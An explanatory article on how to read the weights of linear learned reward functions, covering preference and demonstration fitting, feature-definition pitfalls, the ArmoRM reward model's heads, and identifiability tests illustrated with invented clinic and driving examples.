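# Reading the Weights of a Linear Learned Reward

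## What a linear learned reward is and what its weights are asked to tell us

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and the reward function is the rule that computes it from what happened. This rule is easy to write down for a board game but not for most practical tasks. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently write that trade-off down as a reward function. Researchers therefore often learn the reward function from data about people, either their choices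 between options or recordings of them doing the task.

A linear learned reward is a simple and common form of such a function. It adds up features of an outcome, each multiplied by a fixed weight:

R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wn·fn

A feature is a measurable property of an outcome, a response or a trajectory (the sequence of states an agent passes through). Somebody defines the features, and fitting then supplies the weights. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), for example, a robot arm attaches a leg to a chair. The robot starts with a list of features, such as the angle of the leg and the orientation of the chair, and learns from a person which of them matter. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had 15 features: five for the car's position across the road, including the verge on either side,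 and ten for the distance to the nearest car in the same lane.

People choose a linear reward partly because it has few parameters, which leaves less room to fit noise in the data. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), a robotics paper, compares a linear reward, which has one weight per feature, with a neural network that has two layers of 256 units and more than 65,000 parameters between those layers alone. *DumbleDR* (2021), which predicts which of two visualisations of a data set people will prefer, gives resistance to overfitting and interpretability as its reasons for using a linear model. Its fit started with 23 quality measures and kept only five because it penalised large weights.

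But a linear reward cannot account for anything its features leave out. Katz, Maleki and colleagues note in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) that people typically write the features by hand, and that a poor set gives an inaccurate model of what users prefer.

The relevant appeal of a linear reward is that it is easy to interpret. A reader can take in five weights at a glance, and the sign and size of each seem to show whether a feature counts for or against, and by how much. The accuracy of that reading depends on where the weights came from.

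### Fitting weights to choices between two options

In the simplest kind of data, a person sees two options, A and B, and picks one. The usual assumption about such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance of preferring A is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Equal rewards give A a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. An advantage of 1 for A raises this to 73 per cent, and an advantage of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. When the reward is linear, the difference R(A) − R(B) is a weighted sum, w1·d1 + w2·d2 + ..., where each d is a feature difference, the value of the feature in A minus its value in B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, describes this kind of reward training as logistic regression (the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numbers) on reward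 differences. In the linear case, it is logistic regression on feature differences. If a feature has the same value in both options, that comparison does not help estimate the feature's weight.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a reward for setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, with features such as the share of the population in critical condition and the severity of the current rules. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the current weights are −2 for each critical case per thousand people and −1 for each stage of severity. Policy A leads to 3 critical cases per thousand at stage 2, and policy B leads to 4 per thousand at stage 1.

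1. The feature differences are −1 for critical cases and +1 for severity.
2. The reward difference is (−2)(−1) + (−1)(+1) = 1, so the model predicts A with a probability of 0.73.
3. The person picks A. The prediction fell short of certainty by 0.27.
4. The fit moves each weight by a small step times 0.27 times its feature difference. With a step of 0.1, the weight on critical cases goes from −2 to −2.027 and the weight on severity from −1 to −0.973.

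If the person had picked B, the error would have been −0.73, and both weights would have moved in the opposite direction by nearly three times as much. The procedure repeats this over all the pairs until the adjustments cancel out. If the fit includes no penalty on the weights, the fitted weights are the ones that make each feature's total over the chosen options equal the total the model predicts.

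The result depends on how people are assumed to err. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model in part of their work but warn that it can be limiting. For choices labelled by a language model, they assume no noise and look for weights that reproduce every recorded choice. The predicted choice then depends only on the sign of the weighted sum of feature differences, a rule also used in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024).

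### Fitting weights to demonstrations

Often the data are recordings of people at work rather than comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning fits a reward under which the observed behaviour looks optimal or nearly so. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied a version of this method to the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. That version works roughly as follows.

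1. Average each feature over the demonstrations.
2. Start from some set of weights and work out how an agent would behave under them, on the assumption that paths with more reward are exponentially more likely.
3. Average the same features over the agent's behaviour.
4. Raise the weight of each feature that the demonstrator shows more of than the agent does, and lower the weight of each feature that the demonstrator shows less of.
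5. Work out the agent's behaviour again and repeat until the two sets of averages match.

The push in step 4 is proportional to the gap between the two averages. If the demonstrator spends 60 per cent of the time in the right-hand lane and the agent 40 per cent, the push on that lane's weight is proportional to 0.20. The method is closely related to the one for pairwise choices, because with only two possible paths the assumption in step 2 reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

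Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm reaches the match by another route. In each round it looks for the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), and then computes the best policy for those weights. They also proved why matching is enough for imitation. Write μ for a policy's vector of feature averages and μE for the demonstrator's. Then, for any weight vector w of length at most 1,

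|w·μ − w·μE| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ − μE‖ ≤ ‖μ − μE‖

If the averages differ by no more than some small ε, the two earn rewards within ε of each other, whatever the demonstrator's true weights are. This guarantee is more useful to somebody who wants a car that drives like the demonstrator than to somebody who wants to read the weights, because it covers the behaviour and would hold even if the learned weights were quite wrong. Abbeel and Ng state explicitly that their algorithm need not recover the underlying reward, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents matching the averages as sufficient.

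In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive each weight as a Lagrange multiplier, which acts as a penalty for failing to match the demonstrator's average for that feature. They consider it reasonable to call the weights an estimate of the demonstrator's own if a policy that is optimal under them also matches the demonstrator's averages, though in general many different sets of weights meet this condition.

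### The literal meaning of a weight

However the weights were fitted, the weight on a feature is exactly the change in reward when that feature rises by one unit and all the other features in the model keep their values. Subtracting the reward at f1 from the reward at f1 + 1 cancels everything except w1.

A weight depends on the unit in which its feature is measured, so the −2 in the pandemic example means −2 per critical case per thousand people. It also depends on which other features are in the model, so the same feature can get a different weight when that list changes. Holding the other features fixed is an operation on the formula, and in the world it may be impossible to change one feature without changing the others.

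Reward has no natural unit, but in the Bradley–Terry model, differences in reward are log-odds of being chosen. One more unit of a feature with weight w therefore multiplies the odds by exp(w) if the other features are equal. A weight of −2 multiplies the odds by about 0.14.

### The clinic example

One invented case will serve for the rest of the discussion. A planner divides the capacity of a clinic between two districts, North and South. Four features describe the outcome of any division:

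- N, the number of patients served in North
- S, the number of patients served in South
- T = N + S, the total number served
- G = |N − S|, the gap between the districts, which is never negative and is the same whichever district is ahead

A linear reward that used all four would be R = wN·N + wS·S + wT·T + wG·G, though a particular model may use only some of them. The weights could come from officials' comparisons of pairs of divisions, or from records of how earlier planners divided the capacity.

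### Three questions that readers put to a weight

Suppose a fit to such data gives N a negative weight. People who meet that number tend to ask one of three things about it:

- What does the reward function compute?
- What did the people behind the data care about?
- What will an agent do that optimises this reward?

The weight directly shows only what the function computes. With the other features in the model held constant, the score falls by a fixed amount for each extra patient served in North. Anyone can check this by putting numbers into the formula.

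To draw a conclusion about the officials, we also need the features to cover what they had in mind, the assumed pattern of error to be about right, and the data to be able to distinguish this set of weights from its rivals. The wording of research papers often skips this step. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* treats the weight vector as the user's specific preference, and Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, refer to the weights as the preferences of an individual. This is harmless as a definition inside a model, but it can be wrong as a finding about a person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe one way this happens. Somebody teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table concentrates on keeping the cup upright and lets it pass a laptop at varying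 distances. The recordings look the same whether the person does not mind about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to control the distance. In their model, each feature's true weight is multiplied by the attention the demonstrator paid to that feature, so when attention is near zero, any true weight fits the data equally well. Their remedy is to ask the person for new demonstrations with the laptop in mind.

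The sign of a weight is no more reliable than its size, because correlated features can reverse it. In one of Abbeel and Ng's driving styles, the demonstrator kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, hitting those in the way. The reported weights are +0.0094 for collisions and +0.8126 for the middle lane. If the weights showed what the driver valued, the positive sign on collisions would mean that the driver slightly liked crashing, but the driver was meant to ignore other cars.

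What an agent will do depends on both the weights and what the environment makes possible. Another style in the same experiment was to drive on the right-hand verge and swing back onto the road to hit cars. The fitted weight for the right lane, 0.0590, is slightly higher than the one for the right verge, 0.0564. Yet the policy computed from the full set of weights spent about 73 per cent of its time on the verge and 27 per cent in the lane, presumably because of the traffic and the weights on the other features.

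Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe a display of all features and weights as perhaps the most direct and complete explanation of a reward, but they warn that people who understand every entry may still be unable to work out an optimal plan from it. They therefore propose an experiment that tests the two abilities separately, with some tasks about the weights and others about the behaviour that follows from them. Forecasting the agent's behaviour in the clinic example would require at least the total capacity, the number of patients waiting in each district and the cost of serving them, none of which appears in the weights.

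## Check what each feature's definition allows its weight to mean

Interpreting a weight correctly starts with the list of features, because the list determines what a one-unit increase means and which other features must be held fixed.

### Totals, parts and other dependent features

Suppose that the fit in the clinic example used only the total T and the number served in North, N, and produced

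R = 1.0·T − 0.2·N

The reward rises when the clinic serves another patient from North, even though the weight on N is −0.2. The extra patient adds 1 to N and also adds 1 to T, because T counts everybody, so the reward rises by 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. An extra South patient adds 1 to T alone, which raises the reward by 1.0.

These two figures are total effects. A total effect is the change in reward when a quantity in the world changes and every feature that depends on it changes too. To calculate it, multiply each feature's weight by that feature's change and add up the results over every feature that moves:

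ΔR = w1·Δf1 + w2·Δf2 + ...

The −0.2 is the effect of one more North patient while T stays the same, which requires one fewer South patient (0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2). Replacing T with N + S gives the same function as R = 0.8·N + 1.0·S, so one more North patient raises the reward by 0.8 if S stays the same. Whether the lower weight for North shows bias against North is a separate question. If the model had included N, S and T together, nobody could have changed one of them while holding the other two fixed, and many different sets of weights would have given identical rewards.

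The total effect can also depend on the starting point. The model could also include the gap between the districts, G, with a weight of −0.3. If North is ahead, one more North patient widens the gap, so the total effect is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5. If South is ahead, the same patient narrows the gap, so the total effect is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1.

Features can also depend on each other through cause and effect, not only through arithmetic as in the clinic. The pandemic example had a weight of −1 on each stage of lockdown severity and −2 on each critical case per thousand people. If one more stage prevents one critical case per thousand, its total effect on the reward is −1 + (−2)(−1) = +1, despite the negative weight on severity. The number of cases a stage prevents depends on the epidemic and is not part of the reward function.

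Medical statisticians call the mistake of skipping this calculation the "Table 2 fallacy". *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* credits Westreich and Greenland with popularising the term in 2013. Researchers commit the fallacy when they list all of a model's coefficients in one table and read each as the separate, comparable effect of its variable. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* gives the example of a model that predicts health from education, occupation and income. Education affects health partly through the job and income it leads to. Because the model includes occupation and income, the coefficient on education excludes that part of its effect. The coefficient on income still covers income's whole effect, because income is the last step in the chain.

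When the links are linear, the missing part is easy to restore by multiplying the effects along each path from cause to outcome and then adding the products. *Renal function, calcium regulation, and time to hospitalization* does this for kidney patients. Calcium has an effect of −0.37 on parathyroid hormone, which has an effect of about −0.11 on the logarithm of the time to hospitalisation, so calcium's indirect effect through the hormone is about +0.04. In a reward, the last number on each path is a weight, and the earlier ones describe how the world works.

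### Signs and sizes that come from the coding

A weight's sign sometimes depends only on how somebody entered the data. Suppose a trip costs 40 dollars. If the feature is the cost, 40, a weight of −0.05 contributes −2 to the reward. If the feature is the negated cost, −40, a weight of +0.05 contributes the same −2.

Some methods fix the signs of the weights in advance. Katz and colleagues designed their driving features so that higher values are better, and allowed only non-negative weights. The positive signs in their results therefore come from the design, and the drivers' answers affected only the sizes. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) also starts with non-negative weights, assuming that more is better for every feature, and suggests a range of −1 to 1 where negative weights are necessary. But two of its example features are trip duration in seconds and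 trip cost in dollars. If someone used these features unchanged and kept the default range, the weight on duration could not be negative even for a person who strongly prefers short trips. A reader who did not know about the restriction might take a weight of zero to mean that the person does not mind long trips.

Categories raise a similar problem, because an analyst usually leaves one category out and measures the others against it. Suppose the clinic can hold a session in the morning, afternoon or evening, and that officials value a morning session 0.5 more than an evening one and an afternoon session 0.2 more. The weights then depend on the reference category:

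| Session | Weight with evening as reference | Weight with morning as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | +0.5 | 0 |
| Afternoon | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Evening | 0 | −0.5 |

The differences between sessions are the same in both columns, so the two models make the same predictions. The afternoon weight changes sign because afternoon is better than evening and worse than morning.

Trajectory features should also be checked for whether they are sums or averages. Katz and colleagues sum each feature over every time step of a drive. This causes no problem when all drives have the same number of steps, but otherwise the sum also depends on the drive's length. Suppose drive A lasts 10 steps with a lane-keeping score of 0.9 at each, and drive B lasts 15 steps with a score of 0.7 at each. The sums are 9 and 10.5, so a positive weight on the sum favours B, although A kept to its lane better throughout.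 If a feature is never above zero, such as a penalty for departing from the target speed, a positive weight on its sum favours short drives.

### Curved relations and missing features

A linear reward gives every unit of a feature the same value, but people often do not. For example, a clinic's first doctor matters a great deal, but a second may add nothing if one doctor can see every patient. Fitting a linear reward to such preferences can give a different feature the wrong weight.

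Suppose officials value the first doctor at 2, further doctors at 0 and Saturday opening at 0.5. They compare three clinics, A, B and C, many times, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The linear model has one weight for the number of doctors and one for Saturday opening.

| Clinic | Doctors | Open on Saturday | Officials' value | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
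| B | 1 | no | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | yes | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| D (not in the data) | 1 | yes | 2.5 | 0.5 |

1. The step from A to B adds one doctor and 2 in value, so the weight per doctor is 2.
2. The step from B to C adds a second doctor and Saturday opening, and only 0.5 in value.
3. The model has already credited the second doctor with 2, so the weight on Saturday opening has to be 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

The officials like Saturday opening, but its weight is negative. The model reproduces all three comparisons perfectly, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. It appears only with a clinic like D, which has one doctor and opens on Saturday. The weight can be wrong even when its sign is right. If Saturday opening were worth 3, the same calculation would give it a weight of 1.

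Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) analyse the same fault in political science, where researchers fit linear models to the outcomes of deterrence between states. They show that forcing a linear form on strategic choices is equivalent to omitting variables, the nonlinear terms of the true relation. This biases the estimates, and more data does not remove the bias. In the clinic table, the missing variable is "has a second doctor", which coincides with Saturday opening in A, B and C. A designer can fix this and keep the reward linear by replacing the number of doctors with a feature for having at least one doctor.

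A missing feature may also be something that nobody measured. Suppose officials give 0.7 to every patient served and a further 0.5 to every urgent case, and do not care about districts. About 20 per cent of North's patients are urgent and about 60 per cent of South's. An average North patient is then worth 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8, and an average South patient 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.0. A model with only T and N would give R = 1.0·T − 0.2·N, the same reward as at the start. Here N is a proxy, a feature that stands in for something the model leaves out. If the designers added the number of urgent cases, and the urgent share varied enough between the divisions for the fit to separate the effect of urgency from that of N, the weight on N would go to about zero.

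Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, describe how easily such stand-ins arise in robotics. A person shows a robot arm how to carry a cup so that it stays away from a laptop. From a single demonstration, the robot could equally well infer that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. If the robot's features don't include distance from the laptop, it can explain the demonstration only in those other ways.

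A longer list of features is not always safer. Achen (2005), in *Let's Put Garbage-Can Regressions and Garbage-Can Probits Where They Belong*, disputes the common belief among social scientists that a long list of variables in a linear model will control for everything else. The doctors example supports him, since the model included the number of doctors and still failed to control for it. Each added feature also changes what the other weights hold fixed.

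### A name is not a measurement

A feature's name may describe what its designer hoped to measure rather than what its formula computes. Katz and colleagues call one of their driving features "staying in lane", but the printed formula equals 1 at the centre of a lane and rises with distance from it, to about 1.12 well off the road. A positive weight on that formula would reward leaving the lane. The paper presumably omits a minus sign that the experiment included, but a reader can notice the problem only by checking the formula.

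Names matter more when the features are the output of a trained model. One prominent example is ArmoRM, a reward model that scores the responses of language models. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) first trained 19 outputs, or heads, to predict ratings of qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and safety. They then trained a second network to set the weight of each head based on the prompt. For any one prompt the score is a weighted sum of the heads, but the weights change with the prompt, so there is no single set to read. *reward-lens* (2026) finds that the layer at which ArmoRM's preference forms varies far more from pair to pair than in a reward model with a single output, and attributes this to the prompt-dependent weighting.

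Two of the 19 heads are named "helpfulness". Wang and colleagues kept them separate because 200 annotators in the United States gave the ratings for one and the language model GPT-4 gave them for the other, under different instructions. The weight on either head is the effect of a higher predicted score from one kind of judge while the predicted score from the other stays the same, which is much narrower than the value of being helpful.

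The verbosity head shows how a design choice can produce a negative weight. Most of the heads correlate strongly with verbosity. To stop responses from scoring higher just for being long, Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head, chosen so that the correlation disappeared on a reference data set. Suppose a prompt gives a weight of 0.6 to helpfulness and 0.4 to correctness, and the multiples are 0.3 and 0.2. The effective weight on verbosity is −(0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2) = −0.26. The example on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the model, shows a coefficient of −0.10864 on verbosity. The second network can output only non-negative weights, so the minus sign comes from the correction and is not evidence that the people who gave the preferences disliked long answers.

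Do the heads track their labels? Wang and colleagues report accuracy only for the combined score: 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model that ArmoRM grew out of. A good combined score is compatible with poor labels, because the second network can learn to give little weight to a head that misleads it. A test of the labels has to look at one head at a time:

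1. Collect responses that people have rated separately on several qualities.
2. Pick pairs that differ clearly in the quality on the label and hardly at all in the others.
3. Count how often the head gives the higher score to the response that people rated higher on that quality.

Ordinary preference pairs are a poor substitute. If annotators preferred a refusal to detailed instructions for something dangerous, an accurate helpfulness head may well score the rejected response higher, and the test would count that as a failure. In other pairs the preferred response is better in every respect, so a head that measured only clarity would pass as a measure of honesty. A tester also has to match heads to names correctly. Hugging Face's *ArmoRM Llama3 8B v0.1* lists the 19 names in order, and none of them is "engagement" or "depth", so results under those names can't be matched to a head without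 more information.

### Methods for building the feature list

Researchers have tried to make the feature list depend less on a designer's foresight. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) started from a large collection of simple component features and joined the relevant ones with logical operations such as "and". A driving reward might then include "fast and close to another car" as a feature. The rule for total effects applies here too. With weights of −1 on "fast", −1 on "close" and −3 on the combination, going fast lowers the reward by 1 on an empty road and by 4 near another car. Bobu and colleagues object that the method needs hand-made components with whole-number values, does not suit continuous states, and works only if logical combinations can express the reward. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*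 (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) replaced the weighted sum with a nonlinear function, which removed the fixed weights.

Katz and colleagues kept the weighted sum of four hand-written features and added a fifth feature, computed by a small neural network. Each of 15 drivers answered 100 questions about which of two drives they preferred, and 75 further questions served as a test. The extra feature improved predictions for all but one driver, by 2 to 21 per cent. It also made the other weights harder to read, because it overlapped with the hand-written features for heading and for avoiding collisions. For some drivers the learned feature favoured turning right, and the weight on the hand-written heading feature was large enough to cancel this, so part of that weight was a correction to the neural network.

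Bobu and colleagues had people teach the missing feature directly. The person moves the robot arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, and the robot learns a function whose value falls along the path. A path with 10 recorded positions yields 45 ordered pairs, so a few paths supply a lot of training data. For the laptop, the person starts directly above it and moves outwards. They call the learned feature distance from the laptop, but its value is highest above the laptop, so someone who wants the cup kept away would give it a negative weight. In a user study, run in simulation because of the pandemic, people without expertise taught useful features. Rewards built from novice-taught features did not beat the comparison method as clearly as the other rewards did.

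Shi and Knox describe the whole process of getting from objectives to weights. The designer lists the objectives of a task and asks why each matters, until "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both reduce to "minimise time". The designer then picks measurable variables for the objectives that remain. These variables are often still proxies. For example, the suggested variable for collisions is peak acceleration or jerk, which also rises when a driver brakes hard to prevent a collision.

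The second step removes redundant variables using a diagram of causes and effects. A variable counts as covered if the designer selects it or if all its direct causes are covered, and an algorithm finds the selection that is easiest to measure and covers everything of interest. Suppose the diagram shows distance as the only cause of both fuel use and tyre wear, and distance is easier to measure than either. The algorithm selects distance alone, so its weight has to include the effects of fuel use and tyre wear. Combining these effects in a single weight makes the reward easier to read, but it relies on a complete diagram. If driving style also affects fuel use and the diagram omits it, distance is only a rough proxy for fuel use.

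In the third step, a person compares invented outcomes, and each answer rules out part of the remaining range of weights. Someone who would pay 4 dollars to save 10 minutes values a dollar at no more than 2.5 minutes. If the same person would not pay 12 dollars for the same saving, a dollar is worth at least 0.83 minutes to them. The method chooses each question to split the remaining range as evenly as possible.

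Shi and Knox evaluate the framework only mathematically. They prove that the selection step finds the cheapest cover, and they use earlier results to bound the number of questions, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. The bound assumes that every answer agrees with one fixed set of weights. A single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weights, because later questions search only the range that is left. Shi and Knox report no experiment or user study, so the claim that people without expertise could use the procedure is untested.

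## Check which weights the data can determine

If the clinic model includes T, N and S together, anyone can add an amount to the weight on T and subtract the same amount from the weights on N and S without changing any reward, because T = N + S. The reward 0.8·N + 1.0·S therefore has infinitely many versions. These are three of them:

| Weight on T | Weight on N | Weight on S | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
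|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 1.0 |

North's weight is negative, positive or zero depending on the row, but any given division of the clinic gets the same score in every row. More data cannot show which row is right, because every row gives the same prediction for every possible choice.

Instead, the fitting method determines the weights. Many fits add a small penalty on large weights. Write t for the weight on T, so that North's weight is 0.8 − t and the weight on S is 1.0 − t. A weak penalty on squared weights minimises t² + (0.8 − t)² + (1.0 − t)², which gives t = 0.6, the mean of 0, 0.8 and 1.0, and a North weight of 0.2. A weak penalty on absolute weights gives the median of the same three numbers, t = 0.8, which makes North's weight zero. Deleting S from the feature list makes North's weight −0.2. Under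 the squared penalty, measuring T in tens of patients would move North's weight from 0.2 to about 0.78.

Assuming that only a few features matter does not help, because the versions (1.0, −0.2, 0), (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8, 1.0) all have two non-zero weights. *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking* (2026) proves for a related model that, if at most d weights are non-zero, the solution is unique only when every set of up to 2d features passes a rank test.

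Some quantities are the same in every version. The total effect of one more North patient is always 0.8, and the weight on S always exceeds the weight on N by 0.2. These quantities are identifiable, meaning that the data and the assumptions of the fit determine their values up to overall scale. The scale is undetermined because multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same number changes no choice probability, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows for Gaussian noise. The separate weights on T, N and S are not identifiable.

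### Ranks and null directions

An analyst can find this kind of ambiguity before fitting the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two weight vectors are indistinguishable if they give the same weighted sum of feature differences for every pair that people compared.

1. Build a matrix with one row for each compared pair and one column for each feature, and fill it with the feature differences.
2. Compute the rank of the matrix, which is the largest number of columns that are linearly independent.
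3. If the rank equals the number of features, the choice probabilities determine every weight.
4. If the rank is lower, compute the null directions, which are the changes to the weights that leave every row's weighted sum as it was. A weight is undetermined if any null direction has a non-zero entry for it.

Li and Xu (2026) prove in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* that a rank condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient. In the clinic, three pairs might give the rows (10, 10, 0), (10, 0, 10) and (0, 10, −10) for T, N and S. The rank is 2, and the null direction is (1, −1, −1). If the model also included the gap G, and G varied in a way that no combination of the other features matched, the null direction would have a zero for G, so the data would determine G's weight but not the weights of T, N and S.

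The rank depends on the pairs people saw as well as on the definitions of the features. Suppose the model contains only N and S, but every pair shows two ways of sharing out the same capacity. Each extra North patient then displaces a South patient, so every row has the form (d, −d), and (1, 1) is a null direction. The choices determine only that officials value a South patient 0.2 more than a North patient. With a weak squared penalty, the fitted weights are −0.1 for North and +0.1 for South. The North weight is negative even though officials value every North patient at 0.8, because nobody asked them to compare a larger clinic with a smaller one.

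But a few well-chosen pairs can be enough. Li and Xu give an example with two features and four options, whose feature values are (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). People compare only (0, 0) with (1, 1) and (0, 1) with (1, 0). The feature differences are (1, 1) and (1, −1) up to sign, so the rank is 2 and both weights are identifiable. If a model instead gave each option its own score, these comparisons would not determine how scores in one pair relate to scores in the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that learned scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features linked by similar training comparisons.

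Even with full rank, the weights of features that move together closely can be very imprecise. Another problem arises when the choices are too consistent. Suppose 20 pairs differ only in Saturday opening, and officials always pick the clinic that opens on Saturday. Raising the weight always improves the fit, so without a penalty it grows without limit. A penalty of half the squared weight stops it at about 2.1, and a tenth of that penalty stops it at about 3.9. Li and Xu call this separation, and point out that the size of the estimate then depends mainly on the strength of the penalty. The positive sign comes from the officials' choices, but 2.1 does not measure how much they care about Saturday opening.

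### The region of weights that fits the choices

The rank test relies on the chooser making errors, because the frequency of errors shows how strong a preference is. If the chooser makes no errors, each choice shows only that the chosen option has the higher reward. The weight vector must then lie in a half-space, which is the set of vectors on one side of a plane through the origin. After several choices, any weight vector in the overlap of their half-spaces explains all of them.

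*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) applies this to a delivery robot whose reward has three features: crossing mud, recharging the battery and taking an action. Their weights are proportional to −3, 3.5 and −1. In one demonstration, the robot takes two extra actions to avoid mud. An observer can infer that crossing the mud is at least as bad as two actions, so if each action has a weight of −1, the weight on mud is −2 or lower. In another demonstration, the detour would take four extra actions and the robot drives through the mud, so the weight is −4 or higher. The true value of −3 lies between these bounds. Neither bound constrains the weight on recharging, which would need its own demonstration.

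Lee and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1, which removes the arbitrary scale and excludes the useless solution in which every weight is zero. The possible vectors then form the surface of a sphere. The researchers measure how informative a demonstration is by the area of the sphere that is still viable after it, with a smaller area indicating a more informative demonstration.

The same idea gives a test for whether the choices determine a weight's sign. They do if the lowest and highest values of the weight in the region have the same sign. Suppose officials in the clinic example prefer 9 more South patients to 10 more North patients. With South's weight fixed at 1, North's weight must be below 0.9, so it could be any negative number. If they also prefer 10 more North patients to 7 more South patients, North's weight must be above 0.7 and is therefore positive. A fit to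 the first choice alone would still give a single number for North, without showing how wide the range was.

### Features that never varied

If a feature has the same value in both options of every pair, its column in the matrix contains only zeros and its weight has no effect on the fit. The reported weight then depends on the fitting method. A penalty on large weights sets it to zero, a Bayesian fit returns the prior for that weight, and a fit by small steps without a penalty leaves it at its starting value.

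A zero that arises this way is easily mistaken for indifference. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) analyses this mistake for rewards that a designer writes by hand. In its example, the designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward on maps that contain grass, dirt and the target. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward does not penalise lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

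Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward if it leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment where she tested it. With w for the true weights and β for how reliably she designs, the probability of her choice is proportional to

exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour that her reward produces in the test environment)

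The test maps had no lava, so changing the true weight on lava doesn't affect this expression. Alice's zero is equally likely whether she would hate lava or love it, so the robot's belief about that weight doesn't change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this uncertainty with cautious planning, and in simulation their robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. They acknowledge that this caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, because it has no evidence about gold either.

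Their other case resembles the T, N and S example. The robot has two sensors that each identify the terrain, and they always agree in the test environment. A reward that uses one sensor is then exactly as plausible as a reward that puts the same weights on the other. The choice between these rewards matters on new terrain, where one sensor identifies lava as grass and the other identifies it as the target.

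The corresponding check for a learned reward is to list the values each feature took in the training pairs. If officials never saw a clinic that opened at night, a zero weight on night opening is not evidence that they would be indifferent to it.

### What demonstrations leave open

Demonstrations add another ambiguity because people consider later rewards when they act. Suppose a household robot's reward adds 4.5 whenever a step ends in the kitchen and subtracts 5 whenever a step starts there. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much as a reward now. The 5 subtracted on the next step therefore counts as 4.5 now, which cancels the 4.5 added for ending in the kitchen. The robot behaves exactly as it would if both weights were zero, though a reader could easily invent an explanation for each.

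Changes of this form are called potential shaping. Each state is given a number, which can be any number, and the reward for each step is increased by the discounted number of the state where the step ends minus the number of the state where it starts. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that such changes leave the best behaviour the same in every environment.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) works out how much of the reward remains undetermined when the demonstrator favours better actions but takes every action some of the time. It proves that any assignment of long-run values to the states is compatible with the observed behaviour, and that each assignment corresponds to exactly one reward. In a grid of 36 cells with four actions in each, an unrestricted reward has 36 × 4 = 144 numbers. The four action probabilities in a cell add up to 1,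 so perfect knowledge of the behaviour supplies three independent numbers per cell, or 108 in all. That leaves 36 free numbers, one for each cell.

A linear reward has far fewer parameters, and its features may be unable to reproduce any of the shaped versions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test. Let Φ be the matrix of feature values, with a row for each combination of state and action. Let Ξ be a matrix whose columns generate all the shaping changes, together with the costs in any safety constraints. For the same type of demonstrator, the reward is unique if

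rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

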